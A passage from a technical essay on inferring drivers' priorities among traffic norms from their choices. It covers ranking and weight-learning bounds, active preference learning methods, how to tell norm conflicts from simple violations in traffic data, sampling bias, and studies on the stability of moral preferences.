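Counting the rankings directly gives a much tighter bound. A ranking that mispredicts at least 10% of choices has at most a $0.9^m$ chance of fitting $m$ random choices. There are 87 billion rankings, so the chance that any such ranking fits all $m$ choices is at most 87 billion times $0.9^m$, which drops below 5% when $m$ is 268. Riggle's bound grows more slowly with the number of norms, but at these settings it is smaller only above a billion norms.

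Both figures assume that some ranking fits every choice and that the training conflicts are a random sample of those the learner will face later. Without the first assumption, a standard bound requires about 5,800 choices for 95% confidence that the best-fitting ranking is within ten percentage points of the most accurate one. With 1,682 independent pairs, as many as Helou and colleagues had labels for, the bound would guarantee only that it is within 19 points. A ranking that predicts 90% of choices can still misorder norms that rarely conflict, which is dangerous if those conflicts involve pedestrians.

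Another measure is the number of mistakes a learner makes if it predicts each choice before seeing it. Riggle reports that the best guarantee for existing algorithms in Optimality Theory was $(n^2-n)/2$ mistakes, or 91 for 14 norms, and that no algorithm can guarantee fewer mistakes than the VC dimension. A learner that follows the majority of the rankings that still fit the observed choices makes at most 36 mistakes, because each mistake rules out at least half of those rankings. This is a reason to predict by majority vote over rankings, as Yaman and colleagues do, though early mistakes may still be serious.

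Some records list only what people chose, without the alternatives. *The complexity of unsupervised learning of lexicographic preferences* (Fargier, Gimenez and colleagues, 2022) studies this case, with a company's sales history as the example. It shows that the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of attributes. But its measure of error gives little weight to options that people rarely choose, and it assumes that people choose an option more often the higher they rank it. That assumption is doubtful for norms, because how often a driver crosses the line depends on how often she meets cyclists as well as on her priorities.

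### Narrowing down weights

No finite number of noiseless choices fixes a set of weights exactly, but each well-chosen one narrows the range of possible weights. The driver's two earlier choices put the ratio of her progress weight to her line weight between 2.67 and 8. An observer can ask whether she would wait 45 seconds or cross the line for four seconds. She would be indifferent at a ratio of 5.33, the midpoint, so either answer halves the range. After six such questions, the range is less than 0.1 wide. Asking about a ten-minute wait would be useless, because she would cross at any ratio in the range.

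Fourteen norms have 13 independent ratios between their weights. A good question can halve the volume of the region of weights that fit the answers so far. Halving the range of all 13 ratios reduces that volume by a factor of $2^{13}$, which takes about 13 good questions. After $m$ such questions, the uncertainty about each ratio is therefore at best roughly $2^{-m/13}$ of what it was at the start.

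*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) proves related results for an agent that does a series of tasks for someone. Each task has its own known reward, such as one for parking the car. The person also has an unknown reward that stays the same across tasks, such as one for being courteous to pedestrians.

If the agent can design the tasks, the number of demonstrations it needs grows only with $\log(1/\epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is the permitted error in the unknown reward. The agent gives the person two actions in every state, staying there or leaving for a reference state with a reward of zero. It adjusts the known rewards to test whether the unknown reward of each state is above or below a chosen value. If the unknown rewards lie between −1 and 1, ten demonstrations locate all of them to within 0.001. Ten are enough because each demonstration shows what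 the person would do in every state, which tests all the unknown rewards at once.

If the agent can't choose the tasks, it proposes a policy for each one, and the person demonstrates a better policy only if the proposal falls short by more than $\epsilon$. The agent keeps an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, that contains all the weights that still fit, and plans with the weights at its center. Each correction rules out the half of the ellipsoid on one side of a cut through the center, and the agent draws a new ellipsoid around the rest. With $d$ unknown weights, every correction shrinks the volume by at least a factor of $e^{-1/(2(d+1))}$, which limits the number of mistakes to

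$$2d(d+1)\ln\frac{4\sqrt d}{\epsilon}$$

For 14 weights and a tolerance of 0.1, this is about 2,100. Amin and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee fewer than some constant times $d\log(1/\epsilon)$. If people demonstrate single trajectories instead of complete policies, the upper bound grows by a factor of roughly $1/\epsilon^2$.

The guarantee limits mistakes but doesn't ensure that the agent learns the weights. If every task is alike, the agent soon stops making mistakes and learns nothing more, and it may then fail on a new kind of task.

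### Choosing the next question

Algorithms for active preference learning choose which behaviors to compare. In *Active preference-based learning of reward functions* (2017), Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues constructed pairs of driving trajectories and asked people which one they preferred. They chose each pair to rule out as much of the space of possible weights as they could. In simulated driving, this method found the weights faster than methods that didn't choose or construct their questions. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) attributes its theoretical guarantees to diminishing returns. A question rules out fewer weights when more questions have come before it, so picking the best next question each time is nearly as good as planning the whole series.

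With noisy answers, however, the volume removed can be misleading. *APReL* (2021), a software library for these methods, cites research that found the approach ill-posed and identified cases where it fails. If both trajectories are identical, the logistic choice model gives each answer a probability of one half whatever the weights are, so either answer halves the probability attached to every set of weights. This counts as removing half the volume, the most a question can be sure to remove, although the observer learns nothing.

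Later methods maximize information gain, the expected reduction in uncertainty about the weights. Suppose the observer thinks the driver's progress-to-line ratio is equally likely to be 2.67 or 8, and that she follows the logistic model with $\beta=1$ and a line weight of 0.5. Faced with a 45-second delay, she would have a 27% chance of crossing the line for four seconds at the lower ratio and a 73% chance at the higher one. Her answer gives 0.16 bits of the one bit needed to settle which ratio is right. With a six-second delay, the probabilities are 13% and 17%, and her answer gives only 0.002 bits. Less noise makes good questions far more informative. At $\beta=5$, the 45-second question gives 0.94 bits.

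*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) compared information gain and volume removal with simulated users in four environments. Information gain needed less data and led to fewer wrong answers, especially early on. Letting users answer "about equal" improved volume removal a lot, but learning was still faster with information gain.

Even the lowest reported counts require a person to answer many questions. In a simulation in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026), the learner had to predict preferences with an error of at most 10%.

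| How the learner chose questions | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| At random | 958 |
| By information gain | 563 |
| By a method called boundary lookahead | 413 |

Noise raised all these counts but also increased the relative advantage of choosing questions. For the comparisons with the smallest differences in reward, the researchers couldn't reliably estimate the point at which the error reached 10%. Participants in Karagulle and colleagues' pilot study found even 50 comparisons tiring.

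Questions near the point of indifference narrow the range quickly, but people answer them least reliably. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026) therefore accounts for the expected reliability of answers and constructs pairs that are similar enough to be informative but distinct enough to judge. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) concerns preferences between responses from language models. For its version of the problem, it claims the first guarantee that depends on how difficult the particular preferences are to learn. Earlier guarantees covered only the worst case.

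Constructing questions also takes time. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018) shortens the wait by generating several at once, but the learner then can't use one answer to improve the next question in the batch. Under the guarantee in *Batch Active Learning Using Determinantal Point Processes* (2019), a learner using batches of ten may need up to 30 times as many questions as the best one-at-a-time strategy to remove 95% as much volume.

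Demonstrations can reduce the number of questions needed. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019) starts from demonstrations and then asks for comparisons. In simulation, this was more efficient than a standard method using comparisons alone. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) asks about features that are still underspecified, so it would ask about clearance for the driver who has never broken the clearance norm. This method assumes that a robot can predict which features people will attend to when they answer.

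### Choosing the environment

The conflicts an observer can test depend on the road. Replacing the center line with a concrete barrier forces the driver to choose between waiting and passing close, and varying the traffic ahead changes how long the driver would have to wait. An observer who can change both the road and the traffic can create the conflicts that the halving methods need rather than rely on them occurring naturally.

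Amin and colleagues study an intermediate case, in which the environment is fixed but the agent can choose the known rewards. They prove that the remaining error is inversely proportional to a measure of how widely the available options vary. If the options never differ on some combination of features, that measure is zero, and no choice of rewards can reveal the corresponding part of the person's preferences. For example, if a road is so wide that the driver always leaves enough room, adding a reward for speed can't show how much she values clearance.

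*Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (2025) presents CRED, a method that chooses environments and comparisons together. CRED takes different possible weights, generates the behavior that someone with each set of weights would prefer, and has the person compare the results, including in imagined environments. Unlike Larian and colleagues' teaching method, it doesn't require the true reward in advance. In GridWorld and in navigation on real street maps, CRED approached the true reward faster than earlier methods, and the learned rewards carried over to new environments. *CRED* (2026), a later paper on the same approach, calls generating suitable pairs of trajectories a major challenge for active preference learning.

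### Starting from groups or an expert ranking

Grouping norms reduces the number of conflicts needed, whether or not the observer can choose them, because a single conflict between rules in two different groups settles the order of the groups and therefore of every pair of rules across them. *ScenicRules* sorts its 19 rules into seven groups, which reduces the minimum number of chosen questions from 57 to 13. If conflicts are random and every pair of groups is equally likely to conflict, the expected number needed falls from 598 to 51.

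This saving depends on the rules being grouped correctly. Helou and colleagues' annotators accepted a car going slightly onto the wrong side of the road to avoid coming far too close to another vehicle. An observer who tested only one pair of rules from the two groups could easily miss such an exception. Grouping also doesn't settle the order of rules within each group.

Starting from an expert ranking avoids both problems, because the observer tests every pair of neighbors. If an expert has ranked all 14 norms correctly, 13 noiseless answers confirm it. If the expert has swapped two neighbors, one of those answers reveals the swap, and at most two more confirm where the swapped norms belong. That makes at most 15 answers, far fewer than the 41 that the simple method may need from scratch. With a 16% error rate, confirming a correct ranking takes the 143 answers calculated earlier, so the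 observer needs repeated observations even when the expert ranking is good.

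## How often does ordinary behavior contain a real norm conflict?

An observer who can only watch a driver needs about 289 conflicts, on average, to see every neighboring pair in a ranking of 14 norms. How long that takes depends on how often conflicts occur. The most relevant studies of real traffic count broken rules or dangerous events, which are not the same as norm conflicts.

### Telling a conflict from a violation

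Suppose one driver drifts over the center line for four seconds while changing the radio station, and another crosses it for four seconds to pass a cyclist. A log of rule violations has the same entry for both. Only the second driver faced a conflict, because the first could have stayed in her lane without breaking any norm.

If a noiseless learner mistakes the lapse for a conflict, treating it as a choice between drifting and staying in lane, it gets the inequality $-4\,w_L\ge 0$, which forces the line norm's weight to zero. A learner that makes the same mistake while looking for a strict ranking finds that none fits. Lawful driving teaches a noiseless learner nothing, because any non-negative weights fit a choice that breaks no norm.

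To check whether a violation in a recorded drive came from a conflict, an observer has to rebuild the options the driver had:

1. Check the recording against every norm on the list and mark each violation.
2. Choose a decision point before the violation, when the driver could still have acted differently.
3. Reconstruct the scene at that point, including the other road users and what the driver could see.
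4. Generate the maneuvers that were physically possible from there, and predict how the others would have responded to each.
5. Score every maneuver on every norm. If any of them breaks nothing, the violation was avoidable. If all of them break something, the driver faced a conflict.
6. For a conflict, record which norms each rejected maneuver would have broken, since learners need this to compare it with what she did.

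Missing information in the third step can hide a conflict. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) gives the example of a car that runs a red light to escape an out-of-control truck coming from behind. If the car recorded only the view ahead, the truck is missing from the data, and the driver looks careless.

Missing options in the fourth step have the reverse effect. Trying a thousand maneuvers and finding no lawful one doesn't prove that none exists. A stronger test uses the reachable set, which contains every state the car could get to. Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff mention in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* that such sets can take traffic rules into account. If even a generous estimate of the lawful reachable set is empty, the conflict is real, assuming the observer has predicted the other road users correctly.

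Drivers can sometimes obey two laws that contradict each other. Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, point out that German law gives traffic on a motorway's main carriageway the right of way, but also tells drivers to let cars from an ending lane merge in turn. They call the two rules contradictory because the law never makes the second an exception to the first. But a driver who lets a car in breaks neither rule, because nobody has to insist on a right of way, and the merging driver can then lawfully take the gap.

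### What the traffic studies counted

Every option in a conflict breaks at least one norm, so every conflict results in a violation. The share of drives with a violation is therefore an upper limit on the share with a conflict, as long as both are measured against the same list of norms.

In *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues checked German highway rules against recordings, each several seconds long, of more than 2,500 vehicles. Esterle and colleagues did the same for merging traffic in Germany and China, and the intersection study used recordings from two German intersections. In *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2022) give rates per mile for rarer events.

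| Source | What it counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Maierhofer and colleagues, highways | Vehicles that broke at least one of eight rules | 63% |
| Maierhofer and colleagues, intersections | Vehicles that broke the stop-sign rule | about 10% |
| Esterle and colleagues | Time spent too close to the car ahead | about 8% (Germany), 4% (China) |
| Esterle and colleagues | Lane changes too close to the car behind | about 25% |
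| Liu and Feng | Disengagements, when an automated car's self-driving system stops being in control | 1 per 50,000 miles |
| Liu and Feng | Fatal crashes, at the level of human drivers | 1 per 100 million miles |

On the highways, 37% of vehicles were too close to a car ahead, 22% were speeding and 5% braked unnecessarily. The violation rates for all eight rules add up to about 65%, and 63% of vehicles broke at least one rule, so at most about 2% broke more than one.

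Very few of these violations can have come from conflicts among the eight rules. The rules allow a driver who is too close to drop back and one who is speeding to slow down. They also include exceptions that prevent what would otherwise be conflicts. The rule against impeding traffic applies only to cars at least 54 km/h below the permitted or recommended speed, and hard braking doesn't count as unnecessary when the car ahead is too close. If another car cuts in, the driver has three seconds to restore the gap.

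Most of the stop-sign violations were rolling stops, where a full stop was presumably possible. The 10% figure understates how common these violations were, because most of the recorded vehicles never passed a stop sign and so couldn't break the rule.

The lane changes are more likely to involve real conflicts. A driver in an ending lane who can't find a safe gap has to stop or push in. But Esterle and colleagues didn't test whether a safe gap was available. Their recordings also come from a dataset that focuses on dense traffic, so the rate may be lower on an ordinary road.

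The studies also define the safe-distance rule differently. Esterle and colleagues assume a reaction time of one second, while the highway study assumes 0.3 seconds. At 108 km/h, this difference alone adds 21 meters to the required gap.

Liu and Feng's figures don't give an upper or lower limit on how often norms conflict. Distraction can cause a crash and a sensor fault can cause a disengagement without any norm conflict, but waiting behind a cyclist can involve a conflict even when no one is in danger.

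How often ordinary behavior contains a norm conflict depends on which norms an analyst counts. For driving, conflicts are probably rare if the analyst counts only traffic law with its exceptions. Adding a norm to arrive on time puts every late driver in a conflict, whether they speed or keep to the limit. If the analyst also counts norms for comfort and generous clearance, almost any city drive would contain a conflict.

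### How long an observer has to wait

If conflicts occur independently at an average rate of $r$ per hour, the chance of seeing none in $T$ hours is $e^{-rT}$. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the observer needs

$$T=\frac{\ln 20}{r}\approx\frac{3}{r}$$

At one conflict every ten hours, that is 30 hours. Observing the 289 conflicts would take about 2,890 hours, or eight years for someone who drives an hour a day. This assumes that every pair of norms is equally likely to conflict. If one neighboring pair conflicts only once in 10,000 hours, having a 95% chance of seeing that conflict would take 30,000 hours, or 82 years at an hour a day. In a fleet of 1,000 cars, each car would need to drive only 30 hours, but the records would mix the priorities of many drivers.

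The most serious conflicts are too rare to observe in any one person's behavior. Even if every fatal crash involved a choice between hitting a pedestrian and hitting a vehicle, an observer would need to watch 300 million miles of driving for a 95% chance of recording one such choice.

The same formula shows that short recordings can rule out little. If the 2,500 highway recordings lasted ten seconds each, they would total about seven hours, and finding no conflict in them would still be compatible with one every two and a half hours.

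Liu and Feng argue that rarity also makes learning harder. They consider a learner that improves by following an average over its data, where only a share $\rho$ of the samples is informative and the rest add noise that averages to zero. If a sample's size is unrelated to whether it is informative, dropping the uninformative samples reduces the variance of the average by at least a factor of $1/\rho$, which is a million when one sample in a million is informative.

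In the noiseless case, lawful driving provides no information about the weights, so removing it from a norm learner's data saves computing time but doesn't make the estimated weights more precise. Greater precision requires observing more conflicts.

### Good drivers avoid the informative cases

Whether a drive contains a conflict can depend on how far ahead the driver looks. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Mair and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated car overtaking a long truck as the car approaches a no-overtaking sign. To comply, the car must be in the right-hand lane when it reaches the sign. If it reacts late, it has no lawful option, because it can neither finish overtaking nor drop back in time. Reacting earlier lets it move over and avoid the conflict. Huang and colleagues therefore trained a planner to estimate violations beyond the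 few seconds it plans in detail.

The example also shows that the test's result depends heavily on the chosen decision point. An observer who reconstructs the driver's options just before the sign finds a conflict, but one who starts ten seconds earlier finds a lawful alternative. If the observer goes back far enough, almost every conflict disappears, because the driver could have stayed at home. A sensible starting point is the moment when she could first have noticed the problem, though deciding what she should have noticed is partly a judgment about how well people ought to drive.

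Early avoidance makes conflicts rarer and changes whose conflicts an observer sees. Suppose 90 of 100 drivers look far ahead and face a conflict once in 1,000 hours, while the other ten face one every 20 hours. If each drives for 1,000 hours, the careful drivers contribute 90 conflicts and the careless ones 500. A ranking learned from all 590 would mostly reflect the careless drivers' priorities. The careful drivers' conflicts would tend to be sudden, such as a child running into the road, where reflexes may matter more than priorities.

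Slowing down early does carry some information, because it costs time. Suppose a driver slows before a blind bend and arrives five seconds later than she should. She thinks that otherwise there is a 5% chance of meeting a cyclist too late to do anything but pass 0.8 meters too close. Five seconds is 0.083 minutes, so her choice shows that

$$0.05\times 0.8\,w_C\ \ge\ 0.083\,w_P$$

and the clearance weight is at least 2.1 times the progress weight. If she thought the chance was 10%, the limit falls to about 1.04. A learner could use millions of such small choices, but only if it knew the risks the driver had in mind, and no camera records those.

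### Making conflicts more common

Gressenbuch and Althoff, who work on predicting traffic rule violations, note that critical scenarios are rare, so they seldom appear in recorded datasets. Researchers can simulate these scenarios, rebuild them from accident reports, search large logs for them, or pose them as questions.

Simulation gives researchers the most control over scenes. *Reasonable Crowd*, for example, uses simulated scenes picked to force trade-offs. Simulation can also estimate how rare such scenes are. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* scores each simulated drive by how close in time the car comes to a collision, then estimates how often that score would fall below a safety threshold in standard traffic.

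A common way to do this is to simulate rare conditions more often than they occur and correct for it afterward. Liu and Feng warn that the variance of this method can grow exponentially with the number of variables, which is why most versions handle only short scenes with few moving road users. They add that errors in modeling human behavior make simulations differ from real roads. In the intersection study's simulated traffic-light scenes, about 18% of vehicles broke the traffic-light rule, mostly by stopping slightly too late. A learner could mistake this quirk of the simulator for evidence that drivers give the rule low priority.

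Scenarios rebuilt from collision reports, as in *ScenicRules*, are based on real events, but the reports omit drivers who faced the same situation without crashing. Liu and Feng similarly argue that automated cars need to train on near misses as well as crashes to learn what works.

Searching logs keeps the real drivers, stakes and surroundings, but a search for rare events produces many false alarms. Suppose one clip in 10,000 contains a conflict, and a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the other clips. Out of a million clips, it would flag 90 conflicts and about 10,000 clips without one, and someone would still have to reconstruct the driver's options in every flagged clip. *Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems* (Bai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports that existing predictors of dangerous events tend either to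 be too cautious or to miss events. Its own method works in stages, each with a higher proportion of relevant data. Because the method predicts danger, it would need retraining to find conflicts that are merely inconvenient.

### Conflicts written as exam questions

*DriveCombo* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids searching for conflicts by generating them from traffic rules. The benchmark has about 70,000 multiple-choice questions based on the rules of five countries, with scenes from the CARLA simulator. The hardest of its five levels pairs a rule that requires a type of action with one that forbids it, or two speed rules that no single speed can satisfy. Language models check that both rules could apply at the same place and time.

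The benchmark tests whether AI models know a ranking, and it can't show which ranking people have. Ma and colleagues determine the correct answer to a conflict from a fixed order of nine priorities. Pedestrian safety comes first, followed by making way for emergency vehicles, obeying officers at the scene, traffic lights, signs and road markings. They cite only Chinese law for this order, although the questions cover five countries. Some of these cases may not be conflicts by the six-step test. If the law says an officer's signal overrides a red light, a driver who follows the officer breaks no rule.

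Thirty human drivers answered more than 98% of a sample of questions correctly. They may share the nine priorities, or the wrong answers may have been easy to spot. The best of 14 AI models, GPT-5 pro, scored 87% on questions about single rules but 44% on questions about conflicts, where guessing would give 25%. After training on the benchmark, the best of five smaller models reached 60% on conflicts.

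The format also removes what a learner needs to estimate weights. A question about an ambulance behind a car at a red light has the same right answer whether moving aside means creeping half a meter over the stop line or driving into cross traffic. The models see four still images, and nobody answering is late, in danger or liable for a fine.

### How collecting conflicts can bias the result

The most damaging bias comes from selecting cases by what the driver did. Suppose a driver gets stuck behind a cyclist 100 times, crosses the line 40 times and waits 60 times. A search for line crossings finds all 40 crossings and none of the waits, so a learner would infer that she always prioritizes making progress over not crossing the line.

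If the search also keeps one wait in ten, the sample has 40 crossings and six waits, and she seems to cross 87% of the time. An observer who knows the sampling rates can correct this by counting each wait ten times. If the search keeps no waits, no correction can recover them.

Selecting cases by the situation is safer because it doesn't change what the driver does in it. A learner with the right model of her choices would still infer the right priorities, but one with the wrong model would fit whichever cases the collectors chose. For example, a driver might rank progress above not crossing the line but ignore delays of less than a minute. The collectors pick only long obstructions, where she crosses for 20 seconds rather than wait a minute and a half. A learner that uses weights would infer that a minute of delay is at least 13.3 times as bad as a second over the line. On an ordinary road,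 a car with those weights would cross for four seconds to save half a minute, although the driver would wait.

Over-sampling can also distort a car's predictions. Liu and Feng note that overestimating the probability of dangerous behavior by others makes a car too cautious. A system that imitates drivers in a dataset full of conflicts could instead break rules unnecessarily. A planner with explicit, positive weights is partly protected against this, because an option that breaks no rules always has the lowest penalty, provided the planner finds it.

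## What if the same person resolves the same conflict differently?

Even an unbiased sample of conflicts can contain contradictions. A driver may wait behind a cyclist on Monday and cross the line to pass one on Tuesday, on the same road and in similar traffic. This could have at least four causes, each of which would produce a different pattern in her other choices.

| Cause | Example | Pattern in the data |
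|---|---|---|
| Random error | Her attention wanders | Her choice varies even in identical situations, mostly in close calls, and nothing predicts when |
| Missing feature | She waits only if a child is riding the bicycle | Her choice varies in situations that look identical in the log, but something outside the log predicts it |
| Trade-offs that depend on amounts | She will wait one second but not ten | Her choice switches at a certain amount and is the same whenever the amounts are the same |
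| Change over time | She becomes more patient after a near miss | Her choices agree within each period but differ between periods |

Mistaking one cause for another can be dangerous. If the log doesn't record who is riding the bicycle, a learner that attributes differences in driving to random error would produce a car that treats child and adult cyclists alike.

### A contradiction that comes from the amounts

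Suppose the driver's weights are 5 for passing too close, 2 for crossing the line and 1 per second of waiting. If the cyclist will turn off in one second, the penalty is 1 for waiting and 2 for crossing, so the driver waits. If the cyclist will turn off in ten seconds, the penalty for waiting is 10, so the driver crosses, as she would for any wait longer than two seconds.

Her choices are consistent, but no lexicographic ranking fits both, just as none fits the choices of the earlier driver who would wait half a minute but not a minute and a half. The apparent contradiction arises because a learner that assumes such a ranking ignores how long she would have had to wait.

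Using weights solves the problem only if the learner also measures how long each wait is. If it records the wait in seconds, it can infer from the two choices that one crossing is as bad as waiting somewhere between one and ten seconds, a range that includes the true value of two. A learner that scores every wait as 1 gets the same contradiction as before, whether it uses weights or a ranking.

Random error would make the switch gradual. Under the logistic choice model with $\beta=1$, the driver waits 73% of the time when the delay is one second, 50% when it is two and 27% when it is three. At ten seconds, she waits about once in 3,000 cases. If she waits in one out of five logged cases with a ten-second delay, this kind of error can't explain it, and an observer should look for a missing feature.

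### What the learning methods do with contradictory choices

A logistic learner treats contradictory choices as noise. Suppose the driver faces a four-second delay ten times, and each time waiting has a penalty of 4 and crossing has a penalty of 2. If she crosses nine times, the best-fitting $\beta$ is about 1.1. If she crosses six times, it falls to about 0.2. A learner with $\beta$ fixed at 1 has to fit those six crossings by adjusting the weights instead, until the two penalties differ by only about 0.4.

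The lower precision also affects conflicts she has always resolved the same way. At $\beta=0.2$, the model predicts that 35% of the time she would pass too close rather than cross the line, even if she has never done so. A learner that can also adjust the clearance weight may raise it to compensate. Hüyük and colleagues instead give each level of their ranking its own precision, so inconsistency about the line need not make the model less certain about clearance.

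The greedy ranking procedure stops when every remaining rule has at least one choice against it. Wilson and George (2024), in *Efficient Inference and Computation of Optimal Alternatives for Preference Languages*, prove that a greedy algorithm can test the consistency of many kinds of preference statement. They use the same test for inference, as in the earlier check of whether clearance must outrank progress. With contradictory data, the check is useless, because no ranking fits the choices even before the learner adds an imaginary one. The check therefore "proves" both that clearance outranks progress and that progress outranks clearance.

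The alternative is to settle for the ranking that gets the most choices right. Moussa and Liu (2019), in *Learning Optimal and Near-Optimal Lexicographic Preference Lists*, came very close to this ranking with a genetic algorithm, which also predicted new preferences more accurately than a greedy heuristic. But if choices contradict each other because the amounts at stake differ, even the best ranking can be misleading. Suppose the driver faces 60 one-second delays and 40 ten-second delays. The best ranking puts the line above progress and gets the 40 long-delay choices wrong. With 40 short delays and 60 long ones, the order reverses, although only the traffic has changed and her weights are the same.

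Kasenberg and Scheutz's method ignores how often the demonstrator takes each action, so every contradiction widens the set of permitted actions, and the method gets worse as data accumulate. If a driver slips 1% of the time, the learner has a 63% chance of seeing at least one slip in 100 visits to a given state, and a 95% chance in 300. Once the learner has seen a slip, the method counts it as much as the driver's usual choice.

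### Telling the causes apart

The most direct test is to give someone the same conflict several times. In a questionnaire, the researcher can keep every detail of the scenario constant, so any inconsistency comes from error, change or something outside the scenario, such as mood. The timing of the repeats helps separate these causes. If the driver gives her usual answer with probability $p$ each time, two answers disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, or 18% when $p$ is 0.9. Random error should produce the same rate whether the repeats are ten minutes or a week apart, whereas lasting change should produce more disagreement after a week.

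Inconsistent answers to a repeated question also limit how well any model can predict them. If a driver gives her usual answer 90% of the time, no model can be expected to predict more than 90% of her answers to that question. A model that predicts only 75% is missing a feature, an amount or a change over time. To find out which, the researcher can fit several models and compare their predictions on choices not used for fitting. If adding the length of the wait improves these predictions, amounts matter. If a model trained on early choices predicts later ones worse than it predicts held-out choices from the early period, something has changed.

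A context variable, such as the road surface, should pass the same test because, like the day of the week in the earlier example, it can fit the choices by chance. Suppose a driver faces a conflict four times and a researcher tries 20 irrelevant yes/no variables, each as likely to be yes as no. There is a 93% chance that at least one lines up perfectly with her choices. With ten repeats, the chance falls to 4%. An experiment is more convincing, such as one in which the researcher shows her the same clip once with a child on the bicycle and once with an adult.

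### How stable are moral choices?

The best evidence comes from *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), which asked people which of two patients should get the only available kidney. The relatively few participants answered questions in ten sessions over two weeks, and some questions appeared in every session. On average, people departed from their own majority answer to the controversial questions 10% to 18% of the time, and more often when the decision was difficult. Boerstler and colleagues compare this with the 8% to 20% that Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found earlier for sacrificial dilemmas.

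They also fitted a separate model to each session. Models of the same person agreed on about 80% of cases. Even for a perfectly consistent decision-maker with a lexicographic ranking, agreement was only about 88%, presumably because a model fitted to one session is imprecise. So instability accounts for roughly eight of the 20 points of disagreement.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger study with a similar design. Each session had 60 comparisons between patients described by eight features, such as years on the waiting list, number of dependents and past violent crimes. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the order of the patients and features shuffled. Of the 1,410 participants, the researchers analyzed the 404 who gave valid responses in at least three sessions. Those who dropped out or failed attention checks may well have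 been less consistent, so the results probably understate instability in the full group.

Participants departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. They were most consistent when seven features favored one patient and only one favored the other. The 20% rate is higher than it seems, because the researchers work out the usual answer from the same responses. Someone who flipped a coin at all six presentations in three sessions would appear to depart from their usual answer only 34% of the time, on average.

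Keswani and colleagues argue that instability is not just random noise, because it was higher for people who found a comparison difficult, used more features or took longer to answer. The link with difficulty is weak evidence for this, because they measure difficulty by how close the two patients' scores are in a logistic model, and random error in such a model is most common when scores are close. Random answers could also explain the link with the number of features, since they can make a fitted model spread its weight over irrelevant features.

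There is better evidence that some people's priorities changed. Models of the same person agreed less the further apart the sessions were, although the correlation was weak (−0.12). Imprecise models alone wouldn't produce this pattern, because imprecision doesn't depend on the time between sessions.

Keswani and colleagues then split participants at the median in two ways, by how stable their answers were and by how stable their fitted models were. Among the 147 people who were stable on both measures, the models became simpler over time and relied more on the most important feature. Among the 153 who were unstable on both, the importance of different features shifted greatly. The researchers report that these shifts grew strongly from session to session, but their measure is a running total of squared changes, so it can only grow, even for someone with fixed priorities who answered carelessly.

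Prediction over time is a fairer test. The researchers trained a model on one session and measured its errors in later ones. For the people who were unstable on both measures, the error rate rose with the number of questions since training in three of four cases. Random error at a constant rate would have left it flat. The rise could mean that their priorities changed or that they grew tired and answered more carelessly. Comparing the two answers to each question repeated within a session would help distinguish these explanations, because tired people should contradict themselves more within later sessions.

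Instability also limited how well models could learn a person's priorities. Models trained on individual participants had error rates 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for those who were stable on both.

These were hypothetical choices made by laypeople over a couple of weeks, so they don't show how consistent a surgeon is, or a driver with a cyclist in front of her. Priorities may also change more over years than over days.

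### When choosing questions backfires

The savings from active learning described earlier assume that a person's priorities stay the same. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, simulated people for whom this and other standard assumptions fail. Most of the simulated people had a weight for each of 3 to 15 features and answered up to 50 questions. They compared random questions with two active methods. One asks about the pair closest to indifference under the current model, and the other, a Bayesian method, maximizes information gain.

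In one test, the simulated people changed their weights partway through, for example by dropping every feature except the most important one. With five features and a change after ten questions, the Bayesian method overtook random questioning within ten more questions. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 questions, neither active method outperformed random questioning, and they sometimes did worse. Both methods choose new questions using answers that no longer reflect the person's priorities, so they take longer to recover.

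When a person used more features that the learner couldn't observe, every method became less accurate, and choosing questions through active learning gave a smaller advantage.

The effect of randomness depended on its source. In one version, the simulated person had fixed weights but made errors when comparing the two totals, and the Bayesian method did better than random questions even with a lot of noise. In the other version, the person's weights varied slightly from question to question, and active learning had almost no advantage.

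These two kinds of noise affect answers to repeated questions differently. Suppose two comparisons are equally close overall, but the patients differ on four features in one and on eight in the other. Errors in comparing totals should make the answers to both equally unstable. Varying weights should usually make the answer to the second less stable, because more of the weights affect it.

Keswani and colleagues' 2024 paper suggests ignoring the first few answers or giving older ones less influence. This helps if priorities change early and then settle, but it wastes useful data if the inconsistency is random error. The researcher therefore needs some idea of the cause before choosing a remedy.

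### Noise to average out, or no settled ranking?

A person who resolves the same conflict differently on different occasions may have stable priorities but express them imperfectly. *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024) takes this approach to kidney allocation, sampling people's preferences repeatedly over time so that the result is more likely to reflect deeply held views than fleeting judgments.

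If this reading is right, most inconsistency is also fairly harmless. Under the logistic model with $\beta=1$, a driver choosing between two options whose costs differ by $d$ picks the worse one with probability $1/(1+e^d)$, so her expected loss is

$$\frac{d}{1+e^{d}}$$

This is never more than about 0.28, or about a quarter of a second of waiting with the weights from the waiting example. She often errs when the options are nearly equal, but those errors hardly matter by her own standards.

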